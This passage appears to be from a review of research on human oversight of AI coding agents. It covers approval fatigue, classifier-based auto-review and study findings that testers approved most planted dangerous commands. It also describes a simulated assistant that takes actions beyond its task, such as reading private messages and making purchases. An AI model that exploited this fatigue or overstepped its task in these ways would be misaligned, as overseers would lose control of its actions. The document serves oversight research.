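One sample from OpenAI suggests that harmful requests may be rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that reviews requests in place of the user. Of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, 720 would have required a person's approval under the manual setting. The reviewing agent refused seven of these, or about 1%. A person who made the same decisions would have approved about 99% of the requests, and each of those would have been a false alert. The reviewing agent makes mistakes, and the proportions vary with the setting, but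 the example shows why an approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether a person is paying attention.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, which may make it easier to judge than a command. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how many errors they catch.

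Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents. Almost half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most reported checking more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges (76.6%) or was unexpected (63.6%).

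Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to review its actions more carefully than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

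Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to say they often approved some actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code reported closer review of four of the seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands. All of these figures are self-reports from people who volunteered for a survey, so they could understate how often developers approve actions without looking.

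### Whether people catch dangerous requests

To measure detection, researchers have to plant a request that deserves refusal. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with a coding agent in a test environment and did not know the study's purpose. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a program that judges whether an action is safe, blocked 89% of the same commands.

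Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Nurses similarly responded more slowly when their patients' monitors had produced many needless alarms. But testers who approve everything without reading also reach the fiftieth request sooner, so part of the decline may be because more of the testers who got that far weren't reading the requests.

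It would help to know how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, they were hardly better than chance at recognising dangerous ones late in a session.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may catch more dangerous requests when working on code they care about. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it was making the classifier the default in its product. But even if real users caught far more dangerous requests than the testers did, they would still approve many.

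Data from real sessions are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety checks flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

### Asking less often

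If too many requests tire people, asking less often should help them judge the remaining ones. Yan tested three ways of asking on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions while handling email and a trip. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the task.

One group had to approve every action. For the second group, a language model let through actions that looked harmless and referred the rest to the group. The third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

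| Result | Approve everything | Model filters requests | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of requests that went beyond the task | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Such requests that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

With the model's filter, 70% of the requests deserved suspicion instead of 39%, yet people refused no more of them. They also had more time for each request, about 12 seconds instead of 8 (total time divided by the number of requests). This result goes against the simple expectation that people will respond better once a system removes most of its false alerts. However, a session lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for people to tire or learn that the remaining requests matter more.

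People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the questionable requests they saw. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already made the important decisions. The difference from the group that reviewed everything was statistically reliable, but Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

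Approving an action in this experiment was not always a mistake. In the group that saw every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. Many people probably thought the call was a good idea. Fewer than half approved any of the other six, which included reading bank transactions and posting publicly about the trip.

### Asking at a better time

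The best evidence on timing comes from Zhou and colleagues, who calculated when an agent should pause to have its work checked. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so the chance that the work is still correct shrinks with every step:

chance of no error since the last check = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance that one step goes right. In their shopping task, each of eight steps had an 87.5% chance, so the whole task had only a 34% chance of going right. A check takes time, but it limits how much work the operator has to search and the agent has to repeat:

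expected time for a check = time to confirm + Σ p(first error at step m) × (time to find, correct and redo from step m).

The program adds the expected time for the rest of the task and works backwards from the last step to find the quickest schedule, much as engineers calculate the collision alerts in ACAS X.

In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They finished a task in 229 seconds on average with scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent made an error early and by 2% when it made one in the middle, but added 4.5% when the error came late. Each check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

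This result concerns speed, and does not show that people notice more errors when an agent asks at the right time. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants were likely to look for one. Real operators may see a hundred correct steps for each wrong one. The schedule also minimises only time, so it would give an unwanted purchase the same weight as any other step that takes a few seconds to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions.

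Agents can also decide when to ask for clarification. Anthropic reports that Claude Code does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, but cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

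### Watching instead of approving

Many people stop approving each step as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

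Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that account but do not measure whether the interruptions came in time or prevented harm. About a third of the interruptions provided missing context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The experienced users may also have differed from newer users from the start, since people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it before their 750th session.

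Supervising an agent is itself demanding. Although 83% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Removing approval requests would reduce only part of this work, because the most demanding activities included understanding unfamiliar code and tracking changes across files.

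### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems erodes the attention, judgement and skill that oversight requires. They also warn of a feedback loop, in which developers train new agents on feedback from people whose oversight has already deteriorated. Their position paper contains no new measurements. It draws on earlier research about automation, including the out-of-the-loop problem, and on studies of people who use AI for writing, programming and other work.

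They argue that overseers lose attention within hours and skill over months. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports the first claim but provides no evidence for the second. Testing the second would require following the same overseers for a long time and comparing them with people who kept doing the work themselves. The proposed remedies, such as deliberate pauses, rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue, are also untested in this setting.

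In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose matching the number of reviews to the operator's workload. Their operator is a sailor on a submarine who handles the combat system and monitors a network of nearly a thousand devices. An AI system flags suspicious activity and writes out its reasoning for the sailor to review, but it produces more than anyone can read.

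Such systems usually send people the cases that look riskiest. Conklin and colleagues propose also estimating how busy the crew is from data the submarine already records. A torpedo in the water, more than 15 tracked vessels or three manoeuvres in the past hour would indicate a high workload. During these periods, the system would hold back low-value alerts and show the sailor only the most suspicious step of a risky case. When the crew has time, the sailor would review more cases in full. If communications were open, the system could also send difficult cases to experts on shore.

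An attack may do the most damage when the crew is busy, so the proposal treats exposure separately from workload. Active outside connections would lower the threshold for alerts even if the crew were busy. The system would also keep every hidden case for later inspection and occasionally make the sailor review one, to keep the sailor from relying on the system too much.

No experiment has tested this design, and Conklin and colleagues describe its central claim, that data about the surroundings can predict how well people review, as a hypothesis. The method needs no eye tracker or body sensors, which makes it more practical than many forms of adaptive alerting. But it estimates the workload of a whole room, so it would give the same estimate for an exhausted sailor and a rested one, and it does not detect whether either has already seen the problem.

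### Which older findings carry over

Research with AI agents has tested only a few of the findings from older settings:

| Finding from older settings | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|
| People respond less well after many alerts | Supported by Anthropic's testers, though the decline may partly reflect who reached the later requests |
| Fewer false alerts lead to better responses | Not supported in Yan's short experiment |
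| The best time for an alert depends on the situation | Supported by Zhou and colleagues for time saved, but not tested for errors noticed |
| Acting in time takes less time than understanding the situation | Assumed |
| Operators can complete a shortened alert from what they know | Assumed |
| Alerts can adapt to what the operator has noticed | Assumed |

Shortened alerts may carry over least well to overseeing AI agents. In DroneWorld, a person who heard "battery" could check four numbers, but a developer who sees a short command may have to read an entire script. Gaze may also be less useful, because looking at a page of reasoning is even weaker evidence of understanding than looking at an altitude reading.

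None of these studies tested what operators knew about the agent's work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but self-ratings of awareness are unreliable. A version of SAGAT would suit agents well because, unlike traffic, they are easy to pause. Researchers could ask operators what the agent has changed, why, and what it will do next. If they planted a dangerous request soon afterwards, they could see whether the operators who understood the work were the ones who refused the request.
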